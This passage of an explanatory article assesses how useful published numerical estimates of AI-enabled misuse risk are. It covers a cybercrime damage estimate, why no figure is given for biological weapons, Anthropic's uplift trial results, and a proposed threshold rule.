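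### Whether the numbers help

Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain numbers because other experts can then see exactly where they disagree. If a company reports only that a risk is "low", nobody can tell whether it expects few attackers, few successes or little damage. The cyberattack estimates support this defence. Because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, readers can calculate that the total depends heavily on the assumed success rate without AI and hardly at all on the network test.

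Readers could mistake the $67.9 billion total for a measurement if people quote it without its assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they give single values where the method they follow calls for ranges.

A second argument for numbers is that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen. Smaller predictions are harder to check. An additional $67.9 billion is about 14% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, and the uncertainty in that cost is many times larger than the increase. Researchers would have a better chance of checking a prediction about one kind of crime that victims report consistently, such as invoice fraud. They would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in policing and security.

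For now, these calculations are most useful for comparing safeguards and deciding what to measure next. They are too uncertain to settle whether a company should release a model, unless the answer stays the same under every plausible set of assumptions.

### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and decided not to give a figure. For cybercrime, researchers can at least compare their assumptions with surveys of victims and records of past attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide useful data on how often people attempt them, how often a whole attack succeeds, or how many casualties are typical. Experts could still estimate all three, but they would have no data to check their estimates against.

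There is also no equivalent of the simulated network. A suitable test would have to cover every stage of an attack, still separate the best models, and have support from several organisations, and no existing test does all three. Exam questions mainly cover the stages that depend on information, and many tests of those stages are already saturated. The later stages depend more on materials and practical skill, and if even one stage remains nearly impossible, the overall chance of success stays low.

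That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so a calculation that includes only one underestimates the danger. Automated laboratories and specialised design software may also make the practical stages easier over time.

Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall could both be due to chance.

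Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their ranges as in the ransomware study. The threshold would apply if the overall chance of success rose by more than a set factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the results. Read literally, this condition requires only a 10% chance of such a rise. The improvement would also have to come mainly from the stages that now hold attackers back. Nobody has yet published the estimates needed to apply this rule.
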